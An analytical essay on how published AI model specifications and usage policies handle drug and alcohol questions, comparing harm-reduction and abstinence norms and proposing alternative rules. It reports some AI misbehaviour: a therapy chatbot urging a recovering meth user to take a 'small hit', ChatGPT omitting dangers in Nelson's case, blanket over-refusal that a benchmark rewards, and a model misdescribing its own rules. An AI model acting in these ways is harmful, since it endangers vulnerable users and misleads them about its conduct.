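The next update, on 18 August 2026, mostly dealt with how the assistant should relate to teenagers, but two smaller changes are useful for drug questions. One clarifies how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. If someone begins "since these pills are pure", the assistant should question that premise before answering. The other adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which gives the assistant a reason to admit that it can't identify a pill from a description.

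### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a larger revision that reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

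The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the red-line principles, which include the promise about safety-critical information, are unchanged and that the chain of command is fundamentally the same. So the two root rules can probably still conflict when someone has taken a drug and plans to take more.

OpenAI's new explanation of what root rules are for might make refusals slightly more likely. Mowshowitz found that it puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. Mowshowitz thinks this is a mistake, although most elements of the old explanation remain. For many subjects the shift makes little difference, because what is illegal is usually also harmful. But discussing illegal drugs can make users physically safer, and more emphasis on the law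 gives an assistant a reason to avoid the subject.

OpenAI's material on human agency is more helpful. It wants the model to consider how users might feel about a decision after thinking it over, and gives the example of someone who might recognise that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The example would fit someone four months sober at a wedding. The model may raise such considerations, but OpenAI warns it against privately deciding what somebody "really" wants and then acting on that. This approach resembles motivational interviewing, because the assistant can remind people of their own goals but leaves the decision to them.

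*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Professional norms are clear on naloxone and lost tolerance, which gives the assistant a good reason to share those facts. They are much less clear on moderate drinking for people with alcohol dependence, where British and American guidelines give different weight to the patient's wishes. Social norms vary even more. A group of friends at a Dutch festival and a family in Singapore would disagree about whether the assistant should discuss party drugs at all, and the instruction doesn't specify whose norms to follow.

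The revision also has a section on memory and earlier conversations, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) considers the most interesting part for businesses. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using remembered information about someone without overgeneralising from it. This advice is hard to apply to drug questions. If ChatGPT remembered Nelson's drug problem, as the lawsuit alleges, it should have answered more cautiously. But a person who stopped using heroin ten years ago may not want an assistant to bring it up every time they ask about painkillers.

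Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Examples matter a lot for drug questions because the general rules support more than one answer. It is more important that OpenAI tell the model how to answer the Saturday-night message than that a harm reduction worker and an abstinence counsellor would both accept the answer.

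### Anthropic, Google and MLCommons

Other companies' published policies are shorter and leave more to interpretation. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from using its models to acquire or exchange illegal or controlled substances. It also prohibits breaking any other applicable law, which would include taking drugs wherever that is a crime. But the policy regulates what customers do with the model, and a person who reads a list of overdose symptoms hasn't used the model to acquire or exchange anything. So on any normal reading, the policy permits warnings but doesn't require them.

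The same policy has stricter requirements for high-risk uses, including healthcare advice to consumers. A qualified professional must review the advice before anyone receives it, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. Read strictly, the review requirement would make an automatic harm reduction chatbot impossible, because no charity could have a clinician approve every message while someone waits for a reply. An abstinence app that offered therapy would have the same problem. The policy exempts general wellness advice on things like sleep and stress, but a warning about mixing sedatives is hard to describe as wellness advice.

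Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, as of 2025, prohibit answers that encourage or enable dangerous activities, such as instructions for buying illegal drugs. They also prohibit medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus and could seriously harm someone. This second rule applies equally to false reassurance about a drug and to the false claim that methadone patients are no better off than heroin users. Like OpenAI's rules, the guidelines clearly prohibit help with buying illegal drugs and seem to allow warnings, but whether they allow advice on practical precautions depends on what "enable" means. Google has said it adds protections for teenagers against content about illegal or age-restricted substances.

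MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests AI systems, has a list of hazards that companies can use to compare models. Version 1.0 of its safety benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 categories. Drug crimes such as making or selling narcotics come under non-violent crimes, but drug use has no category of its own. A question about combining two drugs could come under specialised advice, which includes health, or perhaps under suicide and self-harm if the person wants to hurt themselves.

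AILuminate counts an answer as a violation if it enables, encourages or endorses the hazard. A plain warning does none of these, so it isn't a violation. Neither is a refusal, so a model that refused every question about drugs would do very well. A company that trained its models to do well on AILuminate alone would therefore have no reason to fix over-refusal. HRIPBench counts refusals as failures, so a company that relied on it alone would have little reason to let a model decline.

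| Document | What it clearly rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Detailed steps for illicit activities | Warnings to someone who has announced a plan to use |
| Anthropic's usage policy, September 2025 | Acquiring or exchanging illegal drugs | Whether safety warnings count as healthcare advice |
| Google's Gemini guidelines, 2025 | Instructions for buying illegal drugs | Whether precautions "enable" drug use |
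| MLCommons' AILuminate 1.0 | Help with drug crimes | Drug use itself; unnecessary refusals |

None of these documents adopts either norm. They mainly address facilitation, which careful people in both traditions also want an assistant to refuse. Anthropic's and Google's policies avoid the internal conflict in OpenAI's mostly because they are less detailed, but the lack of detail also gives users no way to know what answer they will get.

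### What contradictory rules do to models

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes the spec as a five-level chain of command combined with specific rules for safety and performance. The levels can't settle a conflict between two rules at the same level, and researchers have found evidence that contradictions in the rules affect how models behave.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used a language model to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other, such as being useful to a business and being fair to its customers. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

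OpenAI trains its models to follow the same published rules, the Model Spec, so if they give very different answers to a request, the rules may not make clear how to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that on requests where these models disagreed strongly, they broke the Model Spec 5 to 13 times as often as on other requests. Some of these cases came from rules that contradict each other. For example, the models are supposed to assume that people have good intentions and also to avoid giving information that could cause harm, and many requests make it hard to do both.

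The researchers also asked three AI models to judge whether the answers complied with the Model Spec, and the judges agreed only moderately with one another. This makes the violation rates less precise, but it also supports the main finding, since careful readers should usually agree on whether a clear rule has been broken. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI's models came from different generations, so some of their disagreement may reflect differences in training. The requests were also artificial, and real users less often present such clear dilemmas, although someone who has taken a drug, feels ill and wants to take more does present one.

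Models also fail to follow clear rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against more than 100 statements in those companies' own guidelines. It used each company's models as judges, since a company's model should at least satisfy a judge from the same company. Compliance still differed by up to 20 percentage points between companies. OpenAI now runs its own tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how closely models follow the company's Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star", and KIberblick notes that its October 2026 version still warns that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

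In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance for companies on writing these documents and listed eight unsolved problems.

No one seems to have published a version of the stress test for drug questions, although it would be easy to run. Researchers could write a few hundred messages from people who mention a plan to use a drug, make a copy of each with the plan removed, and send both versions to several OpenAI models. If the models gave the same warnings either way, then in practice the rule on illicit intent would not be preventing warnings. If they refused mainly when people were honest about their plans, the literal reading of the rule would already be affecting the answers people get.

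## How a specification could handle the disagreement

An adult who tells ChatGPT about a plan to take an illegal drug could get a refusal or a list of warning signs, depending on how the model interprets OpenAI's published rules. One more sentence in the model specification could settle the matter. A company might reasonably write any of these five:

1. One tradition for everyone: "Help people make their substance use less dangerous, whether or not they intend to stop." (A company that preferred the abstinence norm would write "Advise people not to use, and give no advice that assumes they will.")
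2. Both traditions: "Explain what each tradition would advise, and let the user choose."
3. The user's goal: "Help people with the goal they have stated for their own substance use, and ask about it if they haven't stated one."
4. The local norm: "Follow the norm the deployer has set, or the official health advice of the user's country if the deployer hasn't set one."
5. A safety floor: "Always give the safety-critical information a question calls for, and let the user's goal, the deployer's purpose and any signs of risk decide the rest."

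OpenAI has a good standard for judging drafts like these. Someone who has read the rule should be able to write an answer to a realistic question that another reader recognises as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. Each of the five drafts fails this standard on different questions.

### Three kinds of pluralism

AI researchers call a model pluralistically aligned if it can serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions of this. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, which it can combine in a single reply. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when asked to. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

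Explaining both traditions is a form of Overton pluralism, while following the user's goal or the local norm requires a steerable model. Distributional pluralism makes little sense for drug advice. If 70% of a country thought an assistant should list the signs of an overdose and 30% thought it should refuse, a model that matched those proportions would refuse three in ten people at random.

W(x) is useful because the number of answers it contains depends on the question. When someone's friend won't wake up, a needle exchange worker and an abstinence counsellor would both say to call an ambulance, so W(x) contains one answer. When someone four months sober asks about having two beers, it contains at least two answers. A specification therefore needs pluralism only for drug questions with more than one answer in W(x).

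These methods seem to have more trouble with health than their general results suggest. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of value-laden health questions in English, found that current alignment techniques may represent the range of views poorly. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) did better with EthosAgents, a system that simulates people with different perspectives and improved all three kinds of pluralism across seven models. But a better score means that the answers represent more points of view, which may not make anyone healthier. A simulated AA member could also easily be a caricature. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this work should rest on identifiable human evidence, which for drug advice would mean asking actual AA members and needle exchange clients.

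### One tradition for everyone

A company that picked one tradition, either harm reduction or abstinence, would have the simplest rule to train and check. Users and critics would also know what advice to expect. To test compliance, the company could have clinicians from the chosen tradition mark a sample of answers. Clinicians from the other tradition should mark the same sample, because they are more likely to notice the rule's drawbacks.

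Those drawbacks affect different people depending on the version. An assistant that follows the harm reduction version treats moderate drinking as an open question, even with someone who has worked hard to stay sober. One that follows the abstinence version never tells someone who is going to take a pill on Saturday which symptoms are an emergency.

The abstinence version would also fit poorly with an example that OpenAI uses to explain its rules. When a user asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company, the good answer helps with the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to consider whether the business is ethical. An assistant that followed both rules would treat a person who wants to sell cigarettes more leniently than a person who smokes them. The two rules don't strictly conflict, because health advice to a smoker is different from a demand for moral justification,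 but a company would struggle to explain the difference in treatment to the smoker.

### Both traditions side by side

Explaining both traditions seems like the fair compromise, and it is now fairly easy technically. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, had a main model draw on several others that represented particular communities, then used another model to merge their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several defensible perspectives.

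The compromise favours harm reduction when the dispute is about whether to share a fact, because presenting both sides means sharing it. Once the assistant has explained what a harm reduction worker would tell the partygoer, the partygoer knows the warning signs, even if the assistant adds that a strict abstinence counsellor would have left them out. Abstinence supporters would influence the wording and the recommendation, but not which facts the assistant shares.

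The same rule works against them in another way on the wedding question. By listing moderate drinking as one of two respectable options, the assistant gives a person with a craving a reason to drink, even though the person still chooses freely.

The rule also needs to limit what counts as a side. An assistant can report that people disagree about whether a methadone patient is "clean", but it would be misleading to present the lower death rate during methadone treatment as one tradition's opinion. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related point about pluralism, that a system shouldn't surface or act on every preference somebody expresses.

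To test the rule, researchers could show an AA sponsor and a needle exchange worker the same answer and ask each whether it describes their own view fairly. They could also reverse the order of the two views. If users mostly chose whichever came first, the assistant's ordering would largely determine their choice.

### The user's goal

The user-goal rule handles the wedding question much better, because the assistant supports sobriety for someone who wants to stay sober. The assistant also helps a moderate drinker drink less, without insisting on a goal they don't have.

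Many people don't state a goal, and others have several that conflict. Drink and Drugs News describes a test in which researchers invented Pedro, a taxi driver who had recently given up methamphetamine and whose withdrawal symptoms were putting his job at risk. A therapy chatbot told him he needed a small hit to get through the week. Pedro wanted to stay off meth and keep his job, and the chatbot addressed the more urgent goal by recommending the drug he had quit. A rule that only requires an assistant to help with the user's goal doesn't clearly forbid this. The rule would also need a clause saying that a goal the person has held for months normally outranks one they mention during a craving.

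The words "their own" also leave a gap. A mother who asks about pills she found in her son's room wants him to stop, and the rule doesn't cover goals people have for someone else. The sensible answer is to tell her the signs of an emergency and help her talk to him, but an assistant would need another rule for that.

Researchers already have a method for part of the testing. *Prompting change*, from the Recovery Research Institute, describes a pilot study in which a chatbot trained in motivational interviewing counselled young adults about alcohol. The researchers checked whether the chatbot was safe and how faithfully it kept to the method. A company could also send its assistant the same message from a user who wants to quit, one who wants to cut down and one who hasn't said, and check that the practical help changes while the facts stay the same. It would then need a simulated user who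 sets a goal on Monday and gives it up on Friday night, since a single message can't show whether the assistant remembers the goal.

### Deployers that have already chosen

The local-norm rule would make official what some deployers already do. The clearest example on the harm reduction side is Drugbot, which the charity Cranstoun runs for adults in the UK who use drugs and for professionals who support them. Two of the people behind it write in Drink and Drugs News' *Time for a chat* that stopping may be the safest option, but that not everybody is ready, able or willing to stop. Cranstoun reports that Drugbot reached more than 6,000 people in its first year.

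Drugbot's norm is built into its design. Its founder told TalkingDrugs that one model sorts each question into a category, such as buying drugs or ways of taking them, and the system then answers from approved sources. According to Filter, it avoids questions about buying or making drugs and directs people to human help when it detects a wound, a first injection or a risk of overdose. Its makers say it won't give information that could lead to or encourage illegal activity. Possessing most of the drugs it covers is a crime in Britain, so they evidently don't count advice on making drug use less dangerous as encouragement.

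Cranstoun also lists dosage among the subjects Drugbot covers. Drugbot's approved sources should make its figures more reliable than a general model's, so a general assistant shouldn't copy Drugbot in covering dosage.

The Banyan Companion, by contrast, is clearly organised around abstinence. The software company HoloMD built it for an American chain of addiction treatment centres, and it checks in every day with people who have left a residential programme in Texas. HoloMD's announcement doesn't use the word "abstinence", but its staff review every conversation and alert the centre's clinicians to cravings, signs of relapse and continued use.

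In March 2026, Banyan Treatment Centers and HoloMD reported the results of a 90-day pilot. About 90% of eligible clients enrolled, and 36% of those monitored set off at least one escalation. Clinical staff received 19 alerts, three of them about relapse. After more than six weeks of silence, one client told the Companion about a relapse that followed a death in the family, and staff contacted the client about 20 minutes later. If those 19 alerts were all the escalations, the pilot monitored at most about 53 people (19 ÷ 0.36). It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the quick response changed the outcome.

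The two services treat privacy very differently, largely because they follow different norms. People can use Drugbot anonymously, which makes it easier to admit to drug use. Banyan's clients know that staff will read what they write, so somebody who has relapsed may keep quiet, as that client did for weeks. But no one phones a Drugbot user who stops responding. A deployer that chooses a norm usually also chooses how much to monitor people, and a specification that covers only the assistant's answers would leave out the monitoring.

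OpenRecovery, an American app for people in recovery, lets users choose an approach. Its assistant, Kai, has separate modes for the twelve steps, cognitive behavioural therapy, a mixture of approaches, and SMART Recovery, a secular self-help programme, according to OpenRecovery. The SMART Recovery Podcast (2026) describes the app as having built the programme's principles into Kai. In Choices Gifts' *Episode 28*, a speaker from the company says that if someone gives a one-sentence answer during step work, the software prompts them for an example or suggests that fear may be behind the answer, drawing on AA's main book or whichever method applies. The twelve-step mode is probably the closest to an abstinence version of Drugbot, since its content comes directly from AA's tradition.

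### Where the local-norm rule runs out

Deployers like these are a good argument for the local-norm rule, because their users have mostly chosen a service that suits them. ChatGPT's users haven't, and it has no outside deployer to set its norm, so the rule would fall back on national health advice. That advice often doesn't cover an adult without a disorder who wants to take a party drug.

In some countries the fallback would be a political position. In July 2026 a government minister praised Singapore's drug officers for keeping the country "safe and drug-free" (Sim, 2026, *Central Narcotics Bureau's Workplan Seminar*). An assistant there that followed the official line would aim at abstinence for everybody. That may well suit most Singaporeans, but the rule as drafted doesn't guarantee an answer to a heroin user who wants to know when to call an ambulance.

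A model can give the right answers without following the intended norm, which makes compliance hard to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied how well models adopt the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models that followed the intended policy to very different degrees still got a similar share of answers right, so their answers alone weren't enough to tell them apart. A recovery app could have the same problem. A model that has adopted the abstinence norm and one that merely refuses anything involving alcohol would both say no if a client asked about having two beers. But if a client wrote that they drank last night and felt ashamed, the first would help them get back to not drinking, while the second might refuse to talk about it. Deployers should therefore test models on lapses, medicines that contain alcohol, and other subjects where a blunt refusal gives the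 wrong result.

### A floor of safety information

The safety-floor rule separates the facts that both traditions want people to have from the aims on which the traditions disagree. It would protect the Singaporean heroin user and the recovery app's client while still letting the app promote abstinence. OpenAI's rules already promise safety-critical information, but that promise doesn't bind deployers. For the floor to work, OpenAI would have to give it the highest level of authority and state that it still applies when a user announces a plan to use drugs.

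The main difficulty is deciding what belongs on the list. A fact should probably qualify only if it can prevent death or serious injury, stays true whatever the pill contains, and has the support of clinicians in both traditions. The signs of an overdose, the loss of tolerance after detoxification, the danger of mixing sedatives, and the risk of seizures when a heavy drinker stops suddenly all easily meet these criteria. "Don't use alone" is a harder case because it saves lives, but an abstinence counsellor could object that it helps somebody plan to use drugs. Advice about amounts doesn't qualify, because it depends on knowing what the drug is.

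Supporters of each tradition would have an incentive to get their favourite advice onto the list, where nobody could switch it off. A harm reduction group might propose advice on keeping cool at a festival, and an abstinence group a line about treatment in every answer. A long list would be ineffective, since people stop reading warnings that appear every time they mention wine. The words "a question calls for" in the draft are meant to prevent this, but they also let a model decide that a question calls for nothing on the list.

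The floor would override some users as well as some deployers. Sam Nelson asked ChatGPT to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry, and the rule would have required ChatGPT to mention them anyway. That is paternalistic, but only mildly, because he could still have ignored the warning.

Compliance with a floor is easier to measure than compliance with a general attitude. Testers can list the facts each question calls for, then check whether they appear when the user mentions a plan, when a deployer has restricted the subject, and when the user has asked for no warnings. But showing that failures are rare takes many questions. If an assistant includes the necessary warning in all 300 test answers, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. To show that it fails less than once in a thousand answers, testers would need about 3,000 answers with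 no omissions.

### The four cases under each rule

| Rule | Party drug this weekend | Four months sober, two beers | Aged 16, safer cannabis use | Leaving opioid detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tradition: harm reduction | Safest not to take it; warning signs and general precautions | Asks what they want; accepts moderation as one possible aim | Advises waiting; explains which products and situations are riskiest | Lost tolerance, naloxone, danger of using alone, long-term medication |
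| One tradition: abstinence | Advises against it; no precautions | No, with help planning the evening | Advises against it; suggests a trusted adult | Lost tolerance as a reason not to use; help staying off |
| Both traditions | Advises against it and gives the warnings | Sets out both views; the user picks | Both prefer waiting; describes what they would tell a teenager who won't | Lost tolerance; explains recovery with and without medication |
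| The user's goal | Gives warnings, then asks about goals | Supports sobriety if that is the goal; otherwise asks why they stopped | Taken literally, helps with safer use | Asks whether they want to stay off; supports that |
| The local norm | Drugbot gives precautions; a recovery app advises against it | A recovery app says no; a moderation programme helps set a limit | Drugbot is closed to under-18s; national advice is usually to wait | A treatment centre contacts its staff; a harm reduction service adds naloxone |
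| A safety floor | Emergency signs and known dangerous interactions; the rest varies | Asks about medicines; then follows the person's goal | Dangers and when to get help; no tips on using | Lost tolerance, overdose signs and naloxone; treatment advice follows the goal |

The rules differ least for the person leaving detoxification. Under the first three rules, the assistant tells everyone about lost tolerance. Under the others, only a badly written deployer policy or an overly literal model would omit this warning. In the party drug case, only the abstinence version of the one-tradition rule withholds the emergency signs in every setting.

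The rules disagree more deeply about the two beers, and the safety floor does little to settle the case because usually no safety-critical fact is at stake. The main exception is that some people who have stopped drinking take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them violently and sometimes dangerously ill if they drink. An assistant should therefore ask about medicines before it says anything reassuring. The rest of its advice depends on the part of the rule that varies with context, so a company that adopted the floor would still need something like the user-goal rule for this person.

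The 16-year-old's question is the hardest because the stated goal is to use cannabis more safely, so a rule that literally follows the user's goal would give the teenager the same help as an adult. Specialist services mostly avoid the problem. Drugbot is for over-18s, and OpenRecovery is rated 18+ in Apple's app store. These limits are understandable, but they leave teenagers with general assistants, so the makers of those assistants can't leave the question to the specialists.

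### Signals that should change the answer

Some facts about a user matter more than the choice of rule. If there are signs of an overdose, such as slow breathing or a person who won't wake, the assistant should first tell the user to call an ambulance, then explain what to do until it arrives. It shouldn't ask about goals or explain any tradition before that.

Suicidal intent is the one signal that should make an assistant give less information about drugs. A warning that two medicines together can stop a person's breathing protects most people, but a suicidal person could learn from it how to die. The safety floor therefore needs an explicit exception for suicidal intent. The assistant should ask directly about suicide, give a crisis line, and encourage the person to put some distance between themselves and the drugs. If they have already taken something, the assistant should treat it as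 an emergency, like any other overdose.

Someone who is currently intoxicated needs a short answer with one thing to do. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano imagine a person who asks late at night whether the pills they have taken are safe, and who may be frightened, alone and unsure what the pills contain. An assistant can't honestly reassure that person. It would do better to ask what they have taken and whether anyone is with them, and to name the symptoms that mean they should call for help. It also shouldn't give advice with conditions attached, like the advice Nelson got about other depressants, because a drunk person may not be able to check the conditions reliably.

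Pregnancy strengthens the case for abstaining from alcohol but weakens the case for stopping opioids. British and American health authorities advise drinking no alcohol during pregnancy, so the abstinence norm matches standard medical advice. For opioid dependence, the World Health Organization has recommended since 2014 that pregnant women take methadone or buprenorphine rather than attempt detoxification. An assistant that urged every pregnant user to stop would give dangerous advice to a woman on methadone. Some American states treat drug use in pregnancy as child abuse, so users may be reluctant to mention it.

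An assistant should change its answer even if a user only hints at being in recovery, such as by using the word "sober", because unneeded caution does much less harm than a relapse. Similarly, it can leave out practical tips when a user seems to be a teenager, but it should never leave out the signs of an emergency because of the user's age.

Designers of recovery chatbots have reached similar conclusions. *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, 2026) describes an assistant that researchers and clinicians planned after interviewing 12 health professionals and 8 patients. The paper recommends that a chatbot refer people to medical care for overdose risk, detoxification and withdrawal instead of giving the advice itself, because all three can involve decisions about medication. The team hasn't yet tested whether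 Suzy affects substance use.

A company can easily test all of these signals by taking one question and adding a single detail at a time. The answer to "Is it safe to stop drinking tonight?" should differ noticeably among a user who is pregnant, one who is already shaking, and one who had two glasses of wine.

### Who should help write the rule

OpenAI collects opinions on its Model Spec through feedback forms, public criticism and what it calls collective alignment, but its own staff approve the final text. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to contentious questions, and it changed some passages where their preferences differed from its rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a model. The principles they chose overlapped roughly 50% with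 Anthropic's own.

Samples like these would poorly represent the people whom drug advice affects most. About 0.3% of the world's adults under 65 inject drugs, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include around three of them, if they answered honestly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes that developers always state whose judgements define success, whether a whole population's, a country's or a smaller group's. That choice could decide the result on the two beers. The general public might well say they are fine, while people in recovery would probably worry much more.

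The Australian Alcohol and Drug Foundation included such groups when it built dib, a chatbot that answers from the foundation's own website. According to the Australian Government's *Helping people access drug and alcohol information safely*, an advisory group of AI specialists, clinicians and people who had used alcohol or drugs shaped the chatbot's ethical framework and evaluation. The foundation also consulted a harm reduction organisation and the wider treatment sector. Healthdirect's *Harnessing AI to help search for drug and alcohol information* explains that a separate clinical group helped decide where general information ends and medical advice begins. An AI company could convene a similar group to write its safety floor, and explicitly include representatives of abstinence programmes.

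The public can reasonably vote on how firmly an assistant should recommend abstinence, or on whether a deployer may forbid it from discussing moderation, but not on factual questions such as whether tolerance falls during detoxification.

### Telling users which norm is in force

OpenAI argues that fairness requires people to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does. For drug advice, this suggests that an assistant should tell users which norm it follows. OpenRecovery largely does this already, because its users can see that they have chosen the twelve-step mode. Users of a general assistant have no such indication, and may mistake an answer that reflects one tradition for the only medical opinion.

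Labeling every answer with the norm it follows has drawbacks. Many people have never heard of harm reduction, and a teenager might take "I follow a harm reduction approach" as permission. In an emergency, any preamble wastes time. The label can also be wrong, since models don't always follow their specifications.

Telling people what the assistant has left out is more important. Somebody who asks a recovery app about a pill and gets only encouragement to stay sober may conclude that the pill has no particular dangers. The app could avoid this by saying, "This service supports people who have decided not to use, so I can't go into that, but a drug information service can." It would still give the safety-critical facts itself. For the two beers, an assistant that supports abstinence could say it is doing so because the person described themselves as sober, so that they can correct it.

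Asking an assistant which norm it follows is not a reliable way to find out. When a writer for Filter asked ChatGPT whether it should be allowed to give advice on harm reduction and drugs, it replied that it would not give dosing advice and was designed not to. When pressed, it said that people had manipulated models like it into giving unsafe answers. A model's description of its rules is itself a product of training, and Nelson's logs show how far its behaviour can drift from that description.

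A company could test whether people understand its published rule by having them read it and predict the assistant's answers to the four cases. If most of them expected a refusal where the assistant gives a warning, people in danger might never ask the assistant.
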